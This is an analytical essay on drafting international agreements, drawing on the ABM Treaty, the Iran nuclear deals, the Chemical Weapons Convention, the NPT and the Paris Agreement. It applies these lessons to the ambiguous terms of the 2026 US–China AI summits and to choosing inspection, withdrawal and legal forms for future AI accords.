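Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on the same day in 1972 as SALT I. The treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, because each side feared that a shield would let the other attack without risking retaliation. In Article V the parties promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

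The American delegation wanted the treaty to cover future devices such as lasers, but Soviet negotiators were reluctant to limit weapons nobody could describe. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. A supplementary text, Agreed Statement D, left the question of future technology for later. If either side created systems based on "other physical principles", specific limits on them would be "subject to discussion".

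In 1983 Reagan announced a research programme on missile defence, including weapons in space. This made it urgent to settle whether the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States to test and develop defences based on new physical principles. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on NBC's *Meet the Press* that it did.

This became the "broad" reading. It treated the list in Article II as complete, so lasers were not an ABM system and Article V did not apply to them. Only Agreed Statement D applied, and it mentioned discussing limits but not refraining from tests. On the "narrow" reading, the word "currently" showed that the list was only an example, so Article V covered anything that did the same job as the items listed. Agreed Statement D then dealt only with new devices at the fixed land sites where the treaty allowed some defences.

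Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the negotiating record showed the Soviets had never accepted the narrow reading. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, and Moscow both rejected the broad reading. By 1985 each government preferred the reading that suited its current programme. Within days the secretary of state, George Shultz, said that the broad reading was justified but that the American programme would keep to the narrow one.

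The Senate reacted most sharply. Sam Nunn, the Democrat whose support Carter had sought for SALT II, studied the ratification record and concluded in 1987 that the Nixon administration had presented the narrow reading to senators. If a later president could adopt a different one, senators could never know what they had approved. Congress barred money for tests that only the broad reading allowed. In 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty on the condition that presidents keep to the interpretation the administration and the Senate shared at the time of the vote. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

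For eight years the two sides argued about whether a weapons test would be legal under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty survived the dispute, and the United States left it in 2002 for other reasons. The drafters had good reason to put off writing a rule for space lasers, since nobody in 1972 could have written a good one. But they could have added one sentence on whether testing had to stop until the parties had talked.

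### Iran and the right to enrich

Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, if enriched further, a bomb. Iran has long argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, gives it a right to enrich. The United States answers that the treaty never mentions enrichment.

On 24 November 2013 Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed an interim nuclear deal in Geneva. They did not recognise a right to enrich uranium in the text, but they wrote that a final agreement would involve "a mutually defined enrichment programme". That day John Kerry, the American secretary of state, told ABC's *This Week* that "there is no inherent right to enrich". President Hassan Rouhani told Iranians on television that the powers had accepted Iran's right.

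Both men needed their claims because Kerry faced a Congress considering new sanctions and Rouhani faced hardliners who saw enrichment as a matter of national honour. Neither quite lied about the text, but Rouhani stretched it further, because agreeing to negotiate over a programme does not mean recognising a right to it.

The contradiction did little harm because the practical terms were exact and everyone knew what Iran had to do. For six months, Iran would enrich no uranium above 5 percent and would dilute or convert its stock enriched to nearly 20 percent. International inspectors would visit the main enrichment sites daily, and the powers would ease specified sanctions.

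The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015 used the same method in more detail. Iran could run 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, at its Natanz plant for ten years. For 15 years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The parties settled how much Iran could enrich without declaring that it had a right to enrich. After the limits expired, they would treat Iran like any other non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

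They also settled who would judge a breach. A complaint would go to a joint commission and, if necessary, to foreign ministers, with time limits at each stage. After that, UN sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by blocking action.

On 8 May 2018 Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping the nuclear limits. He objected mainly that the limits expired and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Both complaints were about terms the drafters had made plain. The precise wording had prevented a quarrel over what Iran had promised, but it could not win over Americans who had never accepted the deal. It did help outsiders assign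 responsibility. America's European allies stayed in the deal and criticised the withdrawal, and when Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, inspectors could report by how much.

Disputes followed where the 2015 arrangements were loosely worded. The accompanying Security Council resolution "called upon" Iran not to test missiles designed to be capable of carrying nuclear weapons. Western governments said Iran's tests defied the resolution, and Iran replied that it had not designed its missiles for that purpose.

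The resolution also named the United States as a "participant" with the power to bring sanctions back, but did not say what would happen if a participant left. In August 2020 the Trump administration claimed that power, and 13 of the other 14 Council members rejected the claim. Britain, France and Germany triggered the same procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

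The unresolved question about rights also came back in May 2025, when Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, told *This Week* that the United States could not allow Iran even 1 percent of an enrichment capability. Leaving the question open had made two agreements possible, but a later government that no longer accepted the numerical limits was free to reopen it.

### Three phrases from the 2026 summits

The American and Chinese governments have used several of these techniques on AI. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, each published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

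| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
| Term for the technology | Both countries agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

Trump wants the new term because, he says, "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Many news reports repeated the American claim that both countries had adopted it. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the difference, said China attached importance to the American position and respected "their choice of the term". "Respects" plays the same role here as "acknowledges" did in 1972. Beijing recognised Washington's use of the term but did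 not adopt it, and Xinhua's report on the November summit still has Xi talking about "artificial intelligence".

This difference is fairly safe to leave ambiguous. Trump can show his supporters a new name without China having changed anything. It would matter only if someone argued that a failure in an ordinary AI system was not an "SI incident", which is one more reason to define an incident. The dates are more open to argument than they seem. The Korea Times took "by November" to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, but neither list specifies whether a talk between leaders counts as an exchange under the dialogue.

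The second phrase is "minimum guardrails". Before the September talks, Trump said he expected no moves towards guardrails, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. On 19 November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

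That is consistent with his opposition to robust regulation at APEC the same day only because "minimum" is undefined. The word "guardrails" does not appear in Xinhua's report of the meeting. The phrase gives Trump an answer to Americans worried about AI and gives officials a heading for future talks. It also lets each government call whatever it already does a minimum guardrail.

The third phrase concerns military decisions, where the ambiguity is more dangerous. Treasury Secretary Bessent described an understanding to CNBC on 20 November and called it one of the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of it. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". In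 the third, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

These are different rules. The first would cover an air-defence system that picks its own targets, but the other two might not. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that one switched the system on. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

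Xinhua's report of the meeting has nothing specific on military AI. In it, Xi repeats his call for human control of AI, and Bessent may have turned that general remark into a military commitment. China may also have agreed to more than it chose to publish. Either way, an American commander who relied on Bessent's account would be relying on a promise that is missing from China's published report. In November 2024, by contrast, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed human control over a specific decision, the use of nuclear weapons, though that statement also included no means of checking compliance.

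### A drafting test

The cases suggest that a drafter can test each open phrase by listing what each government would do over the next year if it followed its own reading in good faith. If the lists match, the ambiguity is probably safe. If they differ, the governments disagree about conduct, and the drafter should settle the disagreement or at least decide how the parties will settle it. Ambiguity about status, motives or final aims usually passes this test, but ambiguity about what a party must do, when it must do it, or who decides whether there has been a breach usually fails.

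| What the drafters left open | Do both readings lead to the same conduct? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's status (1972) | Largely | The formula has lasted, and so has the dispute |
| The pace of cuts in arms sales (1982) | No | Repeated accusations of bad faith |
| How much land Israel must leave, and when (1967) | No | A basis for peace with Egypt, deadlock elsewhere |
| Tests of new missile defences (1972) | No | Eight years of dispute, mostly in Washington |
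| Iran's right to enrich (2013) | Yes, while the limits lasted | The interim deal held, and the question returned in 2025 |
| Whether a party that leaves can restore sanctions (2015) | No | A failed American attempt in 2020 |
| The name "super intelligence" (2026) | Yes, so far | No visible harm |
| "Minimum guardrails" (2026) | Nobody can tell | Too early to judge |
| Human involvement in military decisions (2026) | No | Too early to judge |

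The cases in this table fit the test partly because they helped to suggest it, so they are not independent evidence for it. Resolution 242 is the hardest case. It fails the test badly, but the Council had no clearer text that everyone would accept, and Egypt and Israel eventually made good use of it. Governments therefore shouldn't always refuse to sign a text that fails the test. They can use the test to identify which dispute they are postponing, then ask whether they will be in a better position to settle it later.

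AI agreements will often be unable to leave a disputed term ambiguous. Governments could argue for decades about the word "territories" in UN Security Council Resolution 242 because the land would still be there, but a dispute over whether an AI model is too dangerous to release may have to be settled within days.

Sometimes a definition has to wait, because the technology is changing or nobody knows enough yet. As the ABM Treaty shows, the drafter should then add a date for settling the meaning, a person or body to decide if the parties can't agree, and a rule that applies in the meantime. "Minimum guardrails" could be acceptable with those additions. The two governments might name one practice that both will avoid now, such as helping anyone make a biological weapon, and give their officials six months to propose others.

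Bessent's understanding needs a narrower commitment. A drafter could replace "major military operation" with a promise that no AI system will launch a nuclear weapon, or begin a strike on the other country's territory, unless a human commander has ordered that launch or strike. Trump could still say that he had kept AI free of regulation, and Xi that he had kept it under human control, while their officers followed the same rule.

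## Writing inspection, review and withdrawal clauses that reassure sceptics

Sceptics at home will ask whether their government would catch the other side cheating, what foreign inspectors would learn, and whether their country could withdraw. Legislators who can't judge a limit on warheads or computing power can still ask these questions, and the clauses on inspection, review and withdrawal have to answer them. The answers conflict because stricter inspection makes cheating easier to catch but also lets foreign inspectors learn more, and a clause that makes it easy for one country to leave also makes it easy for its rival.

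### What proof of compliance gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why countries keep building weapons when an agreed limit would save both sides money. They find the usual answer, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a government could prove its compliance by opening enough of its territory. Governments refuse because inspectors looking for a banned weapon will see other things too.

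In one model, a state might arm while a rival monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough that the first state expects to be caught before it gains from cheating. It must also reveal so little that the rival would not do better by using what it learned to attack or arm. As an invented example, suppose the rival needs a 60 percent chance of spotting a violation, and the inspected state can safely allow inspections that give up to an 80 percent chance. Any inspection that gives a chance between 60 and 80 percent would work. But if the state keeps other secrets in the same buildings, so that inspections giving more than a 40 percent chance are dangerous, no inspection clause will satisfy both states.

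Coe and Vaynman prove that without such secrets a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and that monitoring never has to be perfect. How much monitoring is needed also depends on the form of the limit. A cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less checking than a ban, because a few hidden bombs change the balance less.

They test the argument on three periods:

- **Between the world wars.** The naval treaties needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build, mostly in the open. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed them, and Britain refused. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen, which would show France that Britain's promise to defend it was empty.
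- **The Cold War.** In the INF talks the Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept them on their own soil. The final treaty allowed continuous checks at one Soviet missile plant, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type but not how the other missiles worked. Soviet leaders agreed partly because they had decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence.
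- **Iraq after 1991.** Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. The United States was backing plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons.

Iraq fits the theory less well than the other cases. In November 2002 Saddam let inspectors back in, including into his palaces, and they found no active programme, but the United States still invaded. Coe and Vaynman could answer that access granted under threat of invasion would not have lasted, but by then more openness was not persuading the US government.

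Secrecy can also become less of an obstacle as states get used to inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* credits 30 years of mutual inspections with making Moscow and Washington comfortable with the more intrusive checks in New START.

### Who decides what is enough

Coe and Vaynman think domestic opposition results from the rival's refusal to accept checks strict enough to satisfy hawks. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks the hawks' standard can change. In early 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year to police a full nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable. An opponent can always describe another way to cheat. Meeting the objection takes more intrusive checks, the inspected side then restricts access for fear of spying, and the restriction creates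 new doubt. Drafters can slow this cycle by agreeing with sceptics, before the text is final, on how large a violation the checks must catch, how quickly and with what probability.

Better inspection doesn't answer every complaint. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank that distrusts arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the process. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further and says that no meaningful agreement is possible, because America wants stability and its rivals want to overturn the status quo. Coe and Vaynman reply that motives stop mattering once cheating is sure to be detected and met with a response. But that only holds if states do respond, so NIPP's complaint is the more serious one, and addressing it calls for a clause that sets out the consequences of cheating.

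AI is a hard case by this reasoning. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian versions and how widely armies and businesses use them. They found almost no agreements on technologies that were widely used and whose military and civilian versions looked alike, such as drones and cyber weapons. They call this combination the "dead zone", expect military AI to fall into it, and suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of possession.

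Daley is more hopeful about large training runs, which need visible buildings, chips and electricity. But the same data centre may also serve commercial products and intelligence agencies, so a monitor has to learn whether a run broke the limit without learning much else. Chemical plants posed a similar problem.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Many of the relevant chemicals are also used in pesticides, plastics or medicines, so the negotiators could not ban the factories that make them. Instead, they created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and gave it two kinds of inspection. Routine inspections cover plants that governments have declared. Challenge inspections let any member send inspectors to any site in another member's territory, declared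 or not. The inspected government cannot refuse, although three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council can block a request within 12 hours if they consider it frivolous or abusive.

Challenge inspections are tolerable because of managed access, a set of rules that let the host protect secrets during a visit. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to pick a sample of buildings to inspect. It may also restrict laboratory tests to whether a listed chemical is present, so that a company need not reveal what else is in the sample. A host that holds something back must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. The drawback is that inspectors may wait up to four and a half days after reaching the country before they get inside, though they can watch the exits in the meantime.

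American chemical companies helped test these procedures and pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets. Their main trade association then campaigned for the treaty. Like the Montreal Protocol, the convention restricts trade with countries outside it, so the companies stood to lose sales if the Senate rejected it.

No government requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. The threat of one may have deterred some cheating, but governments also feared retaliation and the embarrassment of finding nothing. After Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, other members set up special investigations instead. An inspection clause can reassure a legislature for decades without being used, but a determined cheat may also notice that no one uses it.

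### The Senate's 28 conditions

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. The result had been in doubt. The day before the vote, Moore (1997) wrote in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* that approval had once seemed likely but opponents had since focused the debate effectively.

Months of bargaining produced 33 proposed conditions, and both camps accepted 28 of them. The Senate struck out the other five, which would have stopped the president from ratifying. One required Russia to ratify first, and another demanded a level of confidence in detecting violations that American intelligence agencies could not promise.

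The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* sets out all 28. Several met real worries at little cost to the treaty, because they put duties only on Washington:

- The administration must brief Congress at least four times a year on compliance, and report annually on each country.
- Officials need a search warrant if an owner refuses an inspection.
- The president must certify procedures to protect intelligence sources before sharing information with the OPCW.
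- If a member's cheating threatens American security, the president must consult the Senate and take specified action. If the cheating lasts more than a year, they must discuss whether to stay in the treaty.

The last of these is close to what NIPP's complaint calls for.

Other conditions weakened the convention. One bars samples taken in the United States from going to foreign laboratories, so a government that suspected America would have to trust American chemists. Any other country could copy the rule. Another condition caps the regular American contribution at $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation. Two more withhold half of that contribution if the OPCW fails to set up an internal watchdog or shields an employee who leaks business secrets. Members that fall about two years behind on their dues lose their vote. The Senate declared that this should not apply to America because the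 president does not control Congress, but the Arms Control Association doubted that this argument would work.

The following year, Congress weakened inspections further with the law that put the convention into effect. The law lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, which contradicts the rule that nobody can refuse. The domestic laws that carry out an inspection clause can weaken it, so a drafter should ask to see them early.

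It is hard to know which conditions changed votes. President Clinton (1997), in his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, said the conditions covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern". The most important reassurance may have been a separate letter that Clinton sent on the day of the vote to Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, saying he was prepared to withdraw from the convention if other members used it to spread chemical weapons technology or undermine export controls. Lott then voted yes.

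### Withdrawal, expiry and review

Clinton could make that promise because the convention has a withdrawal clause. A party may leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Nobody else rules on whether the claim is true. The government has to explain itself in public, which makes leaving politically harder but does not prevent it. Most arms control treaties have a similar clause, and the United States left both the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty under six-month versions of it.

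A fixed duration also reassures sceptics, because the agreement will end without anyone having to withdraw. New START had a ten-year term and could be extended once, for five years. The risk is that an agreement expires when relations are bad, as New START did this February. Scheduled reviews, where the parties meet at set intervals to examine how the agreement is working, give critics a date to look forward to, but a review does not by itself let a party leave.

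The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has inspection, review and withdrawal clauses. Every member except the five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promises not to acquire one. Onderco recounts in *Networked Nonproliferation* that the first American and Soviet drafts had no end date, and that America's allies objected. West German officials feared for their industry. The Swiss thought an unlimited commitment hardly conceivable in such a fast-changing field, and Italy's delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, warned that an "iron corset" on future generations might burst.

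Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, except for countries that gave six months' notice. The Soviets refused to make leaving that easy. The final text set a term of 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for further fixed periods. Italy voted for the draft. It had won an end date it could show at home, but not the easy exit it wanted, because the majority's decision would bind every member that had not formally withdrawn.

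By 1995 the European allies had dropped their objections, partly because the United States had given them conventional military aid. The doubters were now developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement, which thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. Some proposals would have made each renewal depend on progress in disarmament. Thomas Graham, a senior American arms control lawyer, had argued that the treaty would continue if members failed to decide, which weakened any threat to block a decision.

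On 11 May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote, and promised stronger reviews and further steps towards disarmament. In doing so, countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best leverage. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, but the treaty remained in force.

### North Korea's exit

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, after inspectors caught it hiding work on plutonium. That June, it suspended the withdrawal just before the notice period ended. In January 2003, after American officials confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment, it declared the withdrawal complete and said only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

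In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, Ford, a former American official, blames China for keeping the Security Council from acting until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. The treaty's members could not agree on whether North Korea had left. At their conferences, the chair kept North Korea's name plate behind the desk rather than display it or throw it away.

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections at the time, later proposed that the Security Council decide in advance to treat a withdrawal notice from a country already caught cheating as a threat to peace. Inspections would continue after the country left. Governments have not adopted the proposal. Ford says Iran wants to keep its own exit easy, while non-aligned members resent any new restriction on a treaty they consider unfair. He supports penalties but concedes that a country facing conquest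 might really need to leave, and that it is unfair to change the terms after countries have signed. Penalties for leaving after a breach therefore belong in the original text.

North Korea probably did not need the Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause to get the bomb, since it was already cheating and could have expelled the inspectors anyway. Lee and Nacht (2020) count only five countries outside the treaty, and only one of them had left it. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2026) argues that detection should count as a success of the treaty. Inspectors did catch North Korea cheating in the early 1990s, and the failure lay in how other governments responded.

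### How easy leaving should be

Most agreements leave governments some way out. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) found, in a random sample of agreements, that fixed terms were more common where the future was more uncertain and governments were more averse to risk. Koremenos's later book, *The Continent of International Law*, reports end dates in over 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones, so sceptics who ask for a way out are asking for something normal. These figures don't show that governments keep flexible promises better, because governments may accept end dates most readily where they have promised little.

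Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, study a milder device, the escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend a promise without breaking the agreement. In their model, leaders can't predict how hard industries will press for protection from imports, so an escape clause makes an initial agreement easier to reach and helps it last. This works only if the penalty for using the clause is set at the right level.

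In an invented example, resisting pressure at home does a leader 3 points of harm in a normal year and 18 in a bad one, and quitting the agreement does 15. If the penalty for suspending is 2 points, the leader suspends every year and the agreement is worthless. If it is 20, the leader quits in the first bad year. If it is 8, the leader keeps the promise in normal years, but in a bad year suspends, accepts the penalty and then returns.

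A costly escape clause works for tariffs because a country can lower them again, but a country that suspends a limit on AI training for six months can keep the model it trained. Such a clause could suit a reporting deadline or a schedule of visits, but for the most dangerous training the notice period for withdrawal matters more. Suppose a country needs six months to train a model above the limit. If it gives 12 months' notice and starts training only when that period ends, its rival has 18 months to respond. With three months' notice, the rival has nine. If the country prepares in secret, the rival may have only the notice period, so inspections need to continue until that period ends.

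Governments will disagree about how hard it should be to leave, depending on how strong they expect to become. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives up more by accepting a difficult exit. American and Chinese leaders may each expect to be ahead in AI, in which case both will want leaving to be easy. Weaker countries may want the same for protection. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans find that exit clauses are more common in international organisations where states can be outvoted, and warn that the clauses may make later departures more likely.

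Making an agreement easier to leave wins votes but makes its promises less credible. Negotiators can decide whether signatories may leave separately from how quickly they may do so, and Lott's vote suggests that sceptics care a good deal about the right to leave. A clear right to withdraw with long notice would probably win most of the votes that a quick exit would, and weaken the agreement less.

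### Clauses for a drafter

Inspection clauses normally apply to both sides, so before offering a visit abroad, a drafter should ask the home security service whether it would accept the same visit at home. American negotiators in the INF talks learned this late.

| Clause | Worry it answers | Weakness it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection of declared sites | Nobody would be checking | Misses sites that a government hides |
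| Challenge inspection of any site | The other side will cheat somewhere else | Opens our own secret sites, and governments may be afraid to use it |
| Managed access, with yes-or-no tests where possible | Inspectors will steal secrets | Gives a cheat time and places to hide things |
| An agreed standard for detection | The checks can never be good enough | Tells a cheat how much might go unnoticed |
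| A deadline for responding to a breach | Our government will look away | May force a confrontation on thin evidence |
| Regular reports to the legislature | Officials will hide problems | Gives opponents more material, and secrets may leak |
| Withdrawal for supreme interests, on long notice | We could be trapped | The rival can leave too, and we can't leave quickly |
| Penalties for leaving after a breach | A cheat can simply walk out | Makes some governments unwilling to sign |
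| Fixed term | The technology will make the deal obsolete | May expire at the worst moment |
| Scheduled review | Nobody will fix mistakes | Reopens old bargains, and may settle nothing |
| Temporary suspension at a price | We may face an emergency | Fails where a country can keep what it gained |

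## Choosing the legal form and winning ratification

Governments can put the same promise into several kinds of legal instrument, and their choice determines who at home must approve it. In the United States, the required approval ranges from two-thirds of the Senate to the president alone. Forms that need fewer votes are quicker, but most make it easier for the next president to withdraw.

American law gets most of the attention here because Senate approval is the hardest to win and American policy can reverse after an election. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and in practice it approves what the party leadership has signed, so Chinese opponents of a deal have to block it before it is signed.

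### Five forms compared

| Form | Votes it needs in Washington | Speed | What a successor must do to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Eight months for New START, over four years for the Chemical Weapons Convention | Give the notice that the text requires |
| Agreement approved by ordinary legislation | A majority in both houses, and often 60 senators to end debate | Under four months for the SALT I Interim Agreement | Give notice, and persuade Congress to repeal any domestic law that came with it |
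| Executive agreement | None | Weeks or months | Give notice |
| Political commitment | None | As little as a day | Stop honouring it |
| Parallel national action | None for the other country's part, and whatever the home measure needs | Days for an order, longer for a law | Reverse the order or repeal the law |

Formal treaties are less durable than their reputation suggests. Presidents took the United States out of the ABM and INF treaties without a Senate vote. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Carter had the power to do so. A 2023 law bars a president from unilaterally withdrawing from NATO, though a president could challenge it as unconstitutional.

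The Senate approves most treaties, but it often changes the terms first. *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower 2008) cites a count of the 40 global treaties that the president sent to the Senate between 1993 and 2000. By the end of 2002, the Senate had approved 31 of them, including 24 with conditions.

One advantage of approving an AI agreement through ordinary legislation is that the same act of Congress can require companies to submit their models to tests. Without such a law, a promise that they will do so is worth little. Scholars disagree about how long agreements approved this way last. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway argued in 2008 that they are more reliable than treaties, because the president can't repeal the statute alone. Julian Nyarko compared how long American agreements survived in a 2019 study and found that treaties lasted longer. But presidents may choose the treaty form for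 the promises they most expect to keep, so his result doesn't show that the form itself makes agreements last longer.

Executive agreements bind the United States under international law on the president's authority alone. They can last when the people who carry them out like them. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for American and Soviet warships operating near each other, outlasted the Soviet Union. But under a 1961 law, only a treaty or an act of Congress may oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". A compute limit that covered military AI would probably fall under that law, while one on commercial models might not.

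A political commitment is easy to make and to abandon. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* gives two examples. Xi's 2015 pledge against stealing trade secrets by hacking was short-lived. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary tried to use the two militaries' crisis phone link, and the Chinese side did not connect the call. A ratified treaty might not have changed the second outcome, since the Chinese military knew the link's purpose and chose not to use it.

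In parallel national action, each government adopts and announces its own measure. On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush declared that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar steps. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and a negotiated treaty would have come too late. But acting this quickly meant that the two governments had not agreed on inspections, and Western officials later doubted that Russia had completed the promised steps.

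### The Paris Agreement

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, each country must prepare a national target, report on it and submit a new one every five years. These procedures are legally binding, but each country chooses its own target and does not break the agreement by missing it.

Obama relied on the Paris Agreement's division between binding and non-binding parts to join without a Senate vote. His administration reasoned that existing American law and the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved, already gave him authority for the binding parts. On the last afternoon of the talks, American lawyers found that the final draft said developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead with targets covering their whole economies. They had expected "should". John Kerry, the secretary of state, told the French chairman, Laurent Fabius, that the United States could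 not join with that word in the text, because a new binding duty to cut emissions would have required the Senate's approval. After hurried talks with other delegations, the organisers treated the word as a drafting error. An official read out the change in a list of small corrections, and Fabius declared the agreement adopted.

The national targets in the Paris Agreement gave every leader something to defend. Obama had promised to cut American emissions by 26 to 28 percent from their 2005 level by 2025, and Xi had promised that China's would peak around 2030. Each could say that his country had set its own target. The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, less than 11 months after its adoption, while the Kyoto Protocol had taken more than seven years.

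The United States then left twice, and the agreement's waiting periods did more than its legal form to delay the exits. Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, but no party could give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and withdrawal took another year after that. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Joe Biden rejoined with a letter on his first day in office. Trump reversed this on the first day of his second term, when only the one-year wait still applied, and the United States was out again on 27 January 2026. That month he also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention, so the Senate's approval had not protected that either.

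No other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement, which counts in favour of letting governments set their own targets. But the UN estimated in 2025 that warming would reach 2.3 to 2.5 degrees even if every government met its pledge, above the agreement's goal of staying well below 2. This fits the pattern Downs and colleagues described. Self-chosen targets make some sense for a harm that builds up slowly from everyone's emissions. They would be a poor fit for dangerous AI training if a single run could do the damage, because everyone's risk would then depend on the country with the loosest target.

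### The dispute over US–China talks

Washington and Beijing have so far chosen the least formal kinds of agreement for AI. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that after the September summit China also announced a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. The governments therefore planned a signed document on military communications but, as far as either side disclosed, none on AI.

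Several American specialists want to keep it that way. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare how they test models for a short list of dangers: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. The talks would not be a negotiation, and neither side would adopt a safeguard because the other had. Export controls, China's openly available models and Chinese access to American models would be off the agenda.

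They cite as precedent the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. They argue that each government already wanted that rule for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only when and where to announce it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes a similar case for what it calls "AI safety in parallel", because it considers binding agreements with strong enforcement probably out of reach for now. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that finance ministries, wanting something to show after a summit, may negotiate binding commitments that America should avoid "at all costs". It would accept hotlines and voluntary norms.

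This approach gives American hawks almost nothing to attack, but it can improve safety only through learning, since a government might adopt a better test that it discovers through the exchange. It does not help a government that is holding back on safety because its rival is racing ahead. Unlike a negotiated limit, it does not commit each side to restrain itself in return for the other's restraint.

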